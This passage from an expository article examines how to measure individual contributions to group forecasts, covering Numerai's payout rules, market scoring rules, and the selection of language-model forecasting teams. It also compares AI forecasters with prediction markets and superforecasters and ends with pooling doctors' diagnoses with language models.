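This apparent mistake follows from measuring the group by correlation, which ignores scale. The opposite model had a correlation of −0.69 with the Meta Model, so about half of its variance came from reversing the Meta Model. Adding a little of that half would have shrunk the Meta Model's predictions without changing their order, which doesn't help a fund that always invests the same amount. The other half was unrelated to the Meta Model and happened to be slightly wrong. If the fund invested less whenever its models disagreed, the opposite model would have saved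 it money and deserved a positive score.

Over many rounds these cases matter less, provided the Meta Model is right more often than not. They still affect risk, because a modeller who stays close to the Meta Model has an MMC near zero in every round.

### The reward for exaggeration

Paying for contribution can also change what people submit. Suppose a group's forecast is the plain average of two probabilities. The other forecaster says 90%, you believe 60%, and your payment is your leave-one-out contribution, measured with the Brier score. Reporting 60% makes the average 75%, but reporting 30% brings it down to 60%, the forecast you think is best. By your own estimate, this raises your expected contribution from 0.0675 to 0.09.

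With $n$ forecasters, if the others average $r$ and you believe $p$, your best report is

$$q=np-(n-1)r,$$

or the nearest possible probability. The more people there are in the group, the more you need to exaggerate. In a group of ten whose other members average 90%, you would say 0%, and even that only brings the average down to 81%.

One person doing this may improve the forecast, if their 60% belief already takes the other forecaster's view into account. But several people doing it at once can overcorrect. Suppose one forecaster says 90% and three others believe 60%. If each of the three expects the other two to be honest, all three report 30%, and the average falls to 45%, which is lower than anyone believes.

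Numerai's modellers can exaggerate how much they differ from the Meta Model by subtracting a fraction of its predictions from their own before submitting them. They can't exaggerate by making all their predictions more extreme, because Numerai uses only the order in which a model ranks stocks and rescales everyone's predictions to the same spread. The table shows what the first model in the earlier example could earn from this subtraction under the 2024 weights.

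| Submission | Correlation with Meta Model | Correlation with target | MMC | Weighted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original predictions | 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| Part of the Meta Model subtracted | 0.66 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| All of it subtracted | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

If Numerai paid only for MMC, the modeller would do best by subtracting everything and submitting predictions that are nearly useless on their own. Because Numerai also pays for correlation, the modeller does best by subtracting only part. Modellers don't have the current Meta Model when they submit, but Numerai publishes past ones, so they can estimate what to subtract.

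The fund wants this when the stake is small, because the subtracted version moves the Meta Model further in a useful direction. It becomes harmful if many modellers subtract the same thing, as with the three forecasters who all said 30%. Participants feared this would happen if Numerai paid on MMC alone. One expected the Meta Model to swing back and forth as everyone chased the same residual. Another compared it to training a neural network without momentum, the technique that smooths each step by combining it with earlier ones.

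### Hanson's market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson devised a way to pay for improvements without rewarding exaggeration. In a market scoring rule, nobody averages the forecasts. There is a public consensus, and anyone can replace it with a forecast of their own. Once the outcome $o$ is known, a person who changed the consensus from $r$ to $q$ receives

$$(r-o)^2-(q-o)^2,$$

which is how much they improved its Brier score, or a loss if they made it worse. The old consensus is fixed by the time they choose $q$, so only the second term depends on their report. The Brier score is proper, so their best report is what they believe.

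Here are your expected payments in the earlier example, where you believe 60% and the other forecaster, or the old consensus, says 90%:

| Your report | Group forecast under averaging | Expected pay | New market consensus | Expected pay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 75% | 0.0675 | 60% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.09 | 30% | 0 |

The most you can expect to earn is the same under both rules, but in the market you earn it by reporting honestly. The sponsor pays each person the change they make to the consensus's score, so the payments add up to the improvement from the first consensus to the last. If the first consensus is 50%, the sponsor pays at most 0.25 per question in total, however many people take part.

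In a market, credit depends on the order in which people report. If the consensus is 50% and two people have the same evidence that the true chance is 80%, the first to report can expect a score of 0.09 and the second gets nothing. The Shapley value would split the credit by averaging over both orders, but a market credits people based only on the order in which they reported.

People may also do better by waiting to report. Suppose a building project will go ahead only if two offices each grant a permit, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, which makes the consensus 25%. Ann knows the first office's decision and Ben knows the second's. If the first office granted its permit and Ann reports at once, she moves the consensus to 50% and expects to earn 0.0625. If she lets Ben report first, there is a 50% chance that the second office also granted its permit. In that case Ben moves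 the consensus to 50%, and Ann then moves it to 100% and earns 0.25. Otherwise Ben moves it to zero and she earns nothing. Waiting therefore earns her 0.125 on average, twice as much as reporting at once. The same is true if the first office refused, and Ben has the same reason to wait for Ann.

This system would also be difficult for a fund to use, because Numerai would have to show everyone its current Meta Model before trading on it so that modellers could improve its predictions one after another.

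### Copies and split stakes

Modellers can open several accounts, so a pay rule also has to work when one person submits the same predictions many times. Paying by Shapley value would reward the copies. Suppose two people have the same information, which is worth 1 to the group however many members submit it. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them opens a second account and submits a copy, there are three identical members with 1/3 each, and the person with two accounts collects 2/3. With nine accounts, that person would collect 9/10.

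As a remedy, *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019), a design for selling training data, reduces each seller's Shapley value according to how similar their data are to everyone else's. Suppose each exact copy elsewhere in the market halves a seller's payment. The two people in the example then start with 1/4 each. If one of them adds a copy, each of the three accounts gets a 1/3 share halved twice, or 1/12, so the person with two accounts gets 1/6, less than the 1/4 they had before copying.

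But the other person's payment has also fallen to 1/12, although that person did nothing wrong. The rule treats someone who copies an answer to collect more money the same way as two people who independently reached the same conclusion. It also no longer pays out the full value of what the group achieved, so it violates the efficiency condition that helped to justify the Shapley value.

Numerai avoids rewarding copies by paying in proportion to stake. Identical predictions have the same MMC, so a modeller with 10 NMR earns the same from one submission as from ten copies with 1 NMR each. Some modellers split their stakes for convenience. One described spreading three models over nine accounts because changing which model each account submitted was quicker than moving stake between accounts. Copying someone else's good model is profitable at first, but the extra stake gives those predictions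 more weight in the Meta Model, which lowers their MMC. This happened to the second signal when its share of the stake rose.

Submitting opposites may be a better trick than submitting copies. As wigglemuse's test showed, a model and its reverse get scores of the same size with opposite signs. With equal stakes, their payouts used to cancel out because the caps on gains and losses were equal. Since November 2026, a modeller can gain up to 200% of a round's stake but lose only 100%. If the weighted score before caps were 150%, one model would gain 150% and the other would lose 100%, so the modeller would profit without knowing anything about stocks. Such a score would be unusual, requiring something like a neutral correlation of 0.06 and a neutral MMC of 0.03. In ordinary rounds the pair would break even at best, because the penalty for changing predictions quickly reduces gains but not losses.

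## Choosing language models for a forecasting team

Numerai's modellers adapt their predictions to the pay rule. A company that runs language models itself doesn't have this problem, because the models earn nothing by copying or exaggerating. But the company pays for every answer, so it has to decide which models are worth paying for. In June 2026, Aitchison and colleagues at the London forecasting company Mantic studied a simple version of this choice, asking which models should supply the forecasts if there is money for five per question.

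### Five places, five models

Aitchison and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, such as whether Discord would announce before July 2025 that it was planning to go public. The candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on other forecasting questions. Each model answered every question three times, from prompts that included research on the question.

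Five places can go to five models in 126 ways. With only three answers per model, no model could fill more than three places, which left 101 possible teams. Aitchison and colleagues scored them all. A team's forecast was the average of its members', kept between 5% and 95%. If $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened, its score on that question was

$$100\,(1+\log_2 p),$$

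which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. A team that gave the actual outcome 80% scored 68, and one that gave it 20% scored −132.

To measure how much the best team needed a model, Aitchison and colleagues banned that model and looked for the best of the remaining teams. A model's *replaceability* is the resulting loss:

$$\Delta_m = S(\text{best team}) - S(\text{best team without } m).$$

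Despite the name, a high figure means that the model is hard to replace.

Replaceability differs from leave-one-out contribution because the buyer can choose the rest of the team again, which can change the ranking. Suppose the clinic can afford only two of its three advisors. The best pair for that Monday was B and C, whose average of 101.5 has a squared error of 2.25.

| Unavailable | Best remaining pair | Squared error | Replaceability | Leave-one-out from B and C |
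|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | B and C | 2.25 | 0 | not in the pair |
| B | A and C | 6.25 | 4 | 78.75 |
| C | A and B | 25 | 22.75 | 33.75 |

Replaceability is a better guide than leave-one-out to which models to buy. Leave-one-out rates B above C because without B the clinic would have to plan with C's 109. But a clinic that couldn't get B would use A, whose forecasts are also low, and lose very little. C is harder to replace because no other member's forecasts are high. Leave-one-out fits a sudden outage, when a member fails to answer and there is no time to find another.

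### Third in accuracy, hardest to replace

| Model | Places in the best team | Replaceability (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4 | 1 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 was only third in standalone accuracy, but the five models' individual scores were within a few points of one another. The differences between teams therefore came mostly from the diversity term of the ambiguity decomposition. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model differed more from it.

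A second test let the weights vary freely. Mixing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in any proportion gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points, and the best mix gave it 56% of the weight.

The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are probably low because each model could replace the other, like the two right-hand gloves in Shapley's example. Aitchison and colleagues banned only one model at a time, so the low figures don't mean that the team could do without both at once.

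### How far to trust the ranking

A gain of 1.7 points is small, equivalent to giving every actual outcome 81% instead of 80%. A few questions could produce it. Suppose four forecasts are 80% and Grok 4's is 40%, so the team's average is 72%. If the event doesn't happen, the team scores 49 points more than it would have with a fifth forecast of 80%. That adds 0.43 points to the team's average score over 113 questions, so four such questions would account for Grok 4's whole advantage.

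Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking as reliable and the sizes as approximate, but the ranking also seems uncertain because only about one point separates Grok 4 from the fine-tuned model.

The best team's score is also partly due to luck, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the team and scored it on the same questions. This luck affects the replaceability figures too. Banning a model leaves 40 of the 101 teams, and the best of those 40 cannot score higher than the best of all 101. So no model can have a negative replaceability figure, and a useless model that happened to be on the winning team would have a positive one.

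Two details of the design favour variety. First, the three-place limit ruled out giving all five places to one model, although the test with free weights allowed this and still produced a mixture. Second, a model with a single place contributed the average of its three answers, so the winning team drew on twelve answers, while a team with three places for one model and two for another drew on six. This difference matters little if a model's repeated answers are nearly the same. Aitchison and colleagues also used only one tournament and ignored differences in the models' prices.

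### Ten bots against 274

Metaculus still runs the tournament, now called FutureEval, and asks its questions before anyone knows the answers. The contestants are bots, complete forecasting programs that may search the news and combine several language models. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of each team and compares the two with a head-to-head score,

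$$100\,\ln\frac{b}{h},$$

where $b$ and $h$ are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. Grok 4's 1.7 points would be about 1.2 on this scale, so the choice between the ten best bots and all 274 mattered roughly ten times as much.

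Metaculus had tested more team sizes in the spring. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. The differences among those teams were too small to be meaningful. Beyond ten, scores fell until they levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus picked the team members using separate questions that the professionals didn't answer, so these results don't have the selection problem of the Mantic study.

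Adding a different model helped at Mantic because the number of forecasts stayed at five and the candidates were about equally accurate. The team became more diverse with almost no loss of individual accuracy. In FutureEval, every bot after the tenth had a worse record than the first ten, and the gap was large. In the spring, the top ten averaged 13 to 19 points above the field. A few bad forecasts may have little effect on a median, but weak bots determine it once they are the majority.

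Large teams also have little left to gain. If $n$ equally accurate members have errors with correlation $\rho$, the expected squared error of their average, as a share of one member's, is

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

| Members | Error correlation 0.2 | Error correlation 0.77 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 274 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With a correlation of 0.2, increasing a team from 10 members to 274 cuts the error by more than a quarter. With a correlation of 0.77, the same increase cuts the error by 3%, and that gain disappears if the larger team's members have squared errors that are 3% higher on average.

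Metaculus did not measure each bot's contribution to the team, so the ten most accurate bots may not have been the best team of ten. Metaculus points out that a bot with a useful speciality could rank too low overall to be picked.

### Why language models make the same mistakes

For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average error correlation between pairs of models was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

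That comparison probably overstates the difference. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters' estimates scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors against outcomes of 0 and 1 still have a correlation of 0.86, because each outcome shifts both errors in the same direction. Averaging can't remove the error this causes, so the table still applies, but a high correlation doesn't prove that the models share misconceptions.

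Spiro's data contain better evidence of shared error. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community. Much of their shared error was therefore avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of surprising outcomes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

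Models agreed more on wrong answers if they were more accurate, came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. On the first leaderboard, the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

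Overall agreement would be a misleading measure of whether two models make the same mistakes, because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions even if their mistakes never coincide. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that adjusts for accuracy and includes the probability each model gives to every answer. It also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

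Spiro suggests three causes: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures. No one has separated their effects in these forecasts. Some of the trend may also come from errors in the tests' answer keys, because two excellent models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

Company names are an unreliable guide to which models are redundant. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

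Shared mistakes also distort scores when one model judges another's answers. The judges in the same study overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. If a developer used a model judge to measure contribution, a model could get credit for making the same mistakes as the judge.

### Answers the models already know

Measuring accuracy and contribution on old questions can be misleading, because the outcomes may be in a model's training data. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models without internet access about 254 events from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Of these events, 94 were settled after every model's training data ended.

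On the initial 208 questions, many of them older, the average forecast of the five small models had a 36% higher error than the average forecast of the ten large commercial models. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

Leaked answers could distort a model's measured contribution even more. The model with the most recent training data would be the only one trained on some of the outcomes, so it would look both accurate and independent of the others. Its apparent contribution would disappear on questions about the future. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second kind of leak, in which the information given to a model includes material from after the forecast date. Live tournaments such as FutureEval avoid both kinds.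 The Mantic study used past questions, so it relied on the models' stated training cutoffs and on date limits for the research to prevent leaks.

Douven also tested whether learned weights could improve on a plain average. On the clean questions, the average had a Brier score of 0.313. The average and all 15 individual models did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. A weighted combination fitted to the older questions scored 0.241, with negative weights for nine models. The size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy ranking. Douven concludes that the method works by exploiting differences between the models' errors.

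The evidence for this is limited. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of statistical significance. Always forecasting 50% would have achieved seven eighths of the improvement over the plain average, so most of the gain may have come from toning down overconfident forecasts. But the weights did add some information. The combination gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't in 63% of pairs, while the plain average did no better than chance.

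### What a new model adds to similar ones

If models keep becoming more accurate and more alike, each new one will tend to contribute less than its own score suggests. When a model joins $n$ others that are equally accurate and equally correlated, the average's expected squared error falls by

$$\frac{1-\rho}{n(n+1)}$$

of a single member's. Raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.9 therefore cuts the newcomer's contribution by more than half.

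Suppose a team has four equally accurate members with an error correlation of 0.77, and one of these three models joins:

| Newcomer's typical error, relative to a member's | Correlation with each member | Fall in the team's squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 2.5% |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | 4.6% |

The third newcomer is the least accurate of the three but helps the most.

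Many bots already rely on closely related models. In a survey of FutureEval's spring contestants, the ten best-placed respondents all said they used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine said they used GPT-5.4. Another model from that family would probably add little to a team of such bots. The best open-source bot, which finished eleventh, included Grok because its forecasts correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

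If a newcomer is accurate enough, the company should replace the team with it instead of adding it to the team. If the newcomer's typical error were 0.7 times an old member's and its correlation with each member were 0.85, adding it would cut the team's squared error by 11%, to 0.74 times an old member's. But the newcomer's squared error alone would be 0.49 times an old member's. By Bates and Granger's condition, the old team should then get no positive weight.

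## An AI forecaster added to a prediction market

A prediction market already provides a group judgment, so measuring what an AI adds to it doesn't require building a team of language models first. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The price reflects what many people know, and it moves quickly. When Elon Musk announced on June 27, 2025, that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, the market's probability of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. To improve on such a price, an AI has to find news that the traders missed or judge the same news better than they did.

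### Does the price already contain the forecast?

Let $m$ be the market price, $f$ the AI's forecast and $w$ the weight on the AI, so that the combined forecast is $wf+(1-w)m$. A researcher uses questions with known outcomes to find the weight between 0 and 1 that minimizes the combined forecast's average Brier score. This amounts to regressing the outcomes on the two forecasts, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

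The combination can never do worse than the price alone on the questions used to choose the AI's weight, because the researcher could have set that weight to zero. So the researcher holds out one question at a time, chooses the weight using the rest, and scores the combination on the held-out question, as Budescu and Chen did with their contribution weights.

The best weight depends on only three numbers: the AI's Brier score $B_f$, the price's Brier score $B_m$, and the average squared gap between the two forecasts, $D$. By the weighted version of the ambiguity decomposition, the combination scores

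$$wB_f+(1-w)B_m-w(1-w)D,$$

which is lowest at

$$w^*=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{B_f-B_m}{D}\right).$$

If this weight is between 0 and 1, the combination's Brier score is lower than the price's by $w^{*2}D$. An AI that is less accurate than the price therefore still gets positive weight if its Brier score is worse by less than $D$. This is Bates and Granger's condition written without the error correlation.

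Econometricians say the price *encompasses* the AI's forecast if the forecast has no useful information that the price lacks, in which case the forecast's best weight is zero. The usual test for forecast encompassing is a regression that lets the coefficients on the price and the forecast take any value, then checks whether the forecast's coefficient differs from zero. This test can detect a forecast that should have a negative weight. But the coefficients become unreliable when the price and the forecast are nearly the same, because the regression can't separate their contributions.

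### A weaker forecaster that improved the price

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran the constrained test on a system they had built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten language-model agents search the news separately, and each gives a probability. A supervising model looks for where they disagree, searches again, and replaces their average if it is confident of a better answer. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so a last step moves the result further away, for example from 70% to 81%.

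The main test used 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. The researchers took forecasts on five dates for each market, 1,610 in all. A second test used 76 easier prediction-platform questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| | Liquid markets (1,610 forecasts) | ForecastBench (76 questions) |
|---|---:|---:|
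| Brier score of the AI | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Brier score of the price | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Brier score of the combination | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the AI (95% interval) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| Weight on the price (95% interval) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) |

On the liquid markets, the AI was less accurate than the price, but combining the two still improved on the price alone. The weights and scores imply that $D$ was about 0.045, so the AI and the price typically differed by 21 percentage points. With that much disagreement, the AI would have received some weight at any Brier score below 0.155.

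There is little room for a gain larger than 0.005. Even a perfectly calibrated price of 87% has an expected Brier score of 0.113, because the less likely outcome sometimes happens. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, estimates that an agent could beat a heavily traded market by only about 0.01 to 0.03.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 1,610 forecasts share only 322 outcomes. The intervals for the two weights also don't quite match, though they should mirror each other because the weights sum to one. If market prices were too cautious, some of the AI's weight may come from bolder forecasts rather than new information.

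Leaked outcomes may also have inflated the AI's contribution. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every ForecastBench question that had at least five suspicious results, the Brier score worsened by only 0.0007. If leaks were about as common for the liquid markets, they would explain only a small part of the gain. A later test used markets that were still open, so no outcome could leak. On the 64 that soon closed, the AI scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but that sample is too small to show which was better.

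On the 76 easier questions, the combination of the AI and the market price did slightly worse than the AI alone. The price seemed to add nothing, partly because the AI had already used it. The AI's score of 0.075 matches that of a version with the price in its prompt, while a version without the price scored 0.085. The price had therefore improved the AI's score by 0.010, but the regression did not count this improvement as part of the price's contribution.

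### When the AI sees the price

Seeing the market price can greatly improve an AI's score without making the AI more useful to someone who also has the price. The best overall AI forecaster in the original ForecastBench study had the price and scored 0.109 on these 76 questions. The price alone scored 0.096, so the AI would have done better by copying it.

Accuracy and contribution can diverge if an AI with the same figures as on the liquid markets starts to report a mixture of its original forecast and the price.

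| Share of the original forecast in the AI's answer | AI alone | Best combination with the price | Contribution to the price |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.0049 |
| 33% | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.0049 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.0025 |
| 0% | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |

An AI that gives its original forecast a weight of 10% and the market price the other 90% is far more accurate than before and beats the price, but it contributes half as much to the group's forecast as it did before copying. Copying the price doesn't hurt the group's forecast until the AI gives its original forecast less weight than the group would have given it. If the AI gives its original forecast a weight of 33%, the group can still reach the best mixture of that forecast and the price, but at 10% the group can do so only by giving the price a negative weight to undo some of the copying.

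*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much seeing the market price helps models on ForecastBench, which runs its baseline models both with and without it. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The typical baseline model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Three quarters of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard scored no higher than that.

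Ranking forecasters by how far they beat the price doesn't change their order if everyone answers the same questions, because subtracting the price's score takes the same amount off every forecaster's score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, 14 of the top 15 model configurations had the price in their prompts. The leader had a Brier score of 0.100, while the price scored 0.069.

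The preprint instead measures contribution by how much a forecast improves the log loss of a regression that already includes the market price. Even a useless forecast appears to improve the regression when it is fitted and scored on the same questions. With $N$ questions, the expected spurious improvement is $1/(2N)$, or 0.002 for a model that answers 250 questions and 0.018 for a person who answers 28. After subtracting this amount, the preprint's estimate of language models' average contribution was 0.001, equivalent to a relative increase of 0.1% in the probability given to the actual outcome. The average did not rise between 2024 and 2026.

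The preprint also compared 17 models with and without the market price in their prompts. Including the price improved every model's Brier score, but the models' average contribution was close to zero in both conditions. Since it was already that low without the price, it had little room to fall.

This is compatible with the AIA result, because most of the models in the preprint used the benchmark's standard prompts, whereas Alur and colleagues' system ran its own searches. Outside entries with research tools contributed an average of 0.004 in the preprint, but that advantage nearly disappears without their best round. Alur and colleagues also found that the market price can partly substitute for research. On the 76 questions, giving the price to a model without search closed 42% of the gap to a model with search.

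Contribution was the right measure for someone who can already see the price, but a single round is far too short to rank individual forecasters by it. When the preprint split the questions randomly in half, the models' rankings by Brier score had an average correlation of 0.87 between the halves, compared with 0.22 for rankings by encompassing coefficient and 0.09 for rankings by improvement in log loss. The averages over thousands of forecasts are much more reliable.

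Another approach, used in *Scoring Probability Forecasts by a User's Bets Against a Market Consensus*, is to score a forecaster by the profit an investor could make by trading on its forecasts. A forecast that copies the market price gives the investor no reason to trade, so it scores zero. Like a market scoring rule, this method rewards forecasters for departing from the consensus in the right direction.

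### Parity with top human forecasters

The AIA study examined what an AI adds to a mostly human judgment. AI forecasters have since improved so much that examining what people add to the AI's judgment makes just as much sense.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, still ranked the superforecasters above every model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

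The superforecasters in that comparison last gave forecasts in 2024, so the leaderboard has to adjust for differences between their questions and the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

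Metaculus's FutureEval tournament avoids the problem because professionals and bots answer the same new questions. The team of top bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, then nearly tied with the professionals in summer 2026. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, though professionals had taken nine of the top ten places the season before.

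Rough parity therefore seems well supported for ordinary forecasting questions, but combining the two sides can still help. When two forecasters are equally accurate, the best weight on each is one half, and the combination beats either of them by $D/4$. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the gain is 0.01, twice what the AIA system added to the liquid markets. If they differ by 5 points, the gain is only 0.0006.

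### What people still add

A group's contribution can fall even if its members forecast as well as before. This would happen if a group of people had a Brier score of 0.111, like the liquid markets, and an AI improved while the typical gap between its forecasts and the group's stayed at 21 points.

| AI's Brier score | Best weight on the AI | What the AI adds to the people | What the people add to the AI |
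|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.126 | 33% | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 0.111 | 50% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.095 | 67% | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 0.066 | 100% | 0.045 | 0 |

The people's accuracy is the same in every row, but their contribution falls from 0.020 to zero. A contribution measured against last year's AI is therefore a poor guide to whom to keep this year. If the AI's forecasts also move closer to the people's because their errors become more correlated, each side can add even less at the same accuracy.

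The best evidence that top forecasters add something to a market is also from 2024. In the Vaticinus preprint, the forecasts of 23 superforecasters reduced log loss by an average of 0.09 beyond the market price, equivalent to multiplying the probability given to the actual outcome by 1.09. The language models added nothing on the same 56 questions. The 95% interval for the difference between superforecasters and models ran from 0.004 to 0.177, so the size of the superforecasters' advantage is very uncertain.

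Some of that advantage probably came from newer information. In the preprint, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.087, against 0.131 for the price. Dominus used the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the price the forecasters saw. On nearly the same questions, the scores were then 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the price. Much of the gap in the preprint may therefore reflect what happened in those ten days.

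A newer test found no gain from combining human forecasts with those of a stronger AI. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), human evaluators and 20 language models forecast how business ventures would turn out. Combining the best human with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the model's own correlation. Adding all the other people and models didn't help either. The best human was chosen after the results were in, which should have favoured the combination.

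Still, a person may have something to add even when a combination performs worse. An equal-weight average helps only if the weaker forecaster's Brier score is worse by less than $D/2$, while a well-chosen weight helps if the gap is less than $D$, so a person who harms a plain average may still deserve a small weight. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tried several standard ways of combining rankings, but none of them estimates how much weight the weaker forecaster should get.

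People may also help by working with an AI instead of forecasting separately. Xu and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant was prompted to be overconfident. This shows what the AI added, but a study would also have to compare the assisted forecasts with the AI's own to show what the people added.

Independent human forecasts are becoming harder to find for such comparisons. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If a person's forecast includes the AI's research, a regression on both forecasts can undervalue the AI, just as it undervalued the price that the AIA system had seen.

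People may have more to add on questions that current benchmarks rarely include. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) considers conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. An earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters, and they were working on a new benchmark to measure the difference.

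## Medical diagnosis: pooling doctors with AI

Human judgments made without AI are easier to find in medicine than in forecasting, because thousands of doctors have diagnosed practice cases on their own. Researchers can combine those diagnoses with a language model's by a fixed rule and measure how much the doctors and the model each add. Because the doctors never see the model's answer, they can't follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right.

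*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on cases with known answers. About 3,700 doctors, most still in training, had given 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

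### Merging ranked lists

Doctors may use different names for the same disease, so the researchers first matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. The first diagnosis on each group member's list gets one point, the second gets half a point, the third gets a third of a point, and so on. The rule multiplies these points by the member's weight, adds them up for each diagnosis, and ranks the diagnoses by their totals.

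Suppose a model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a doctor lists only the clot. If the model has a weight of 1.5 and the doctor a weight of 1, pneumonia gets 1.5 points from the model. The clot gets 0.75 from the model and 1 from the doctor, for a total of 1.75, so it ranks first even though the doctor has less weight.

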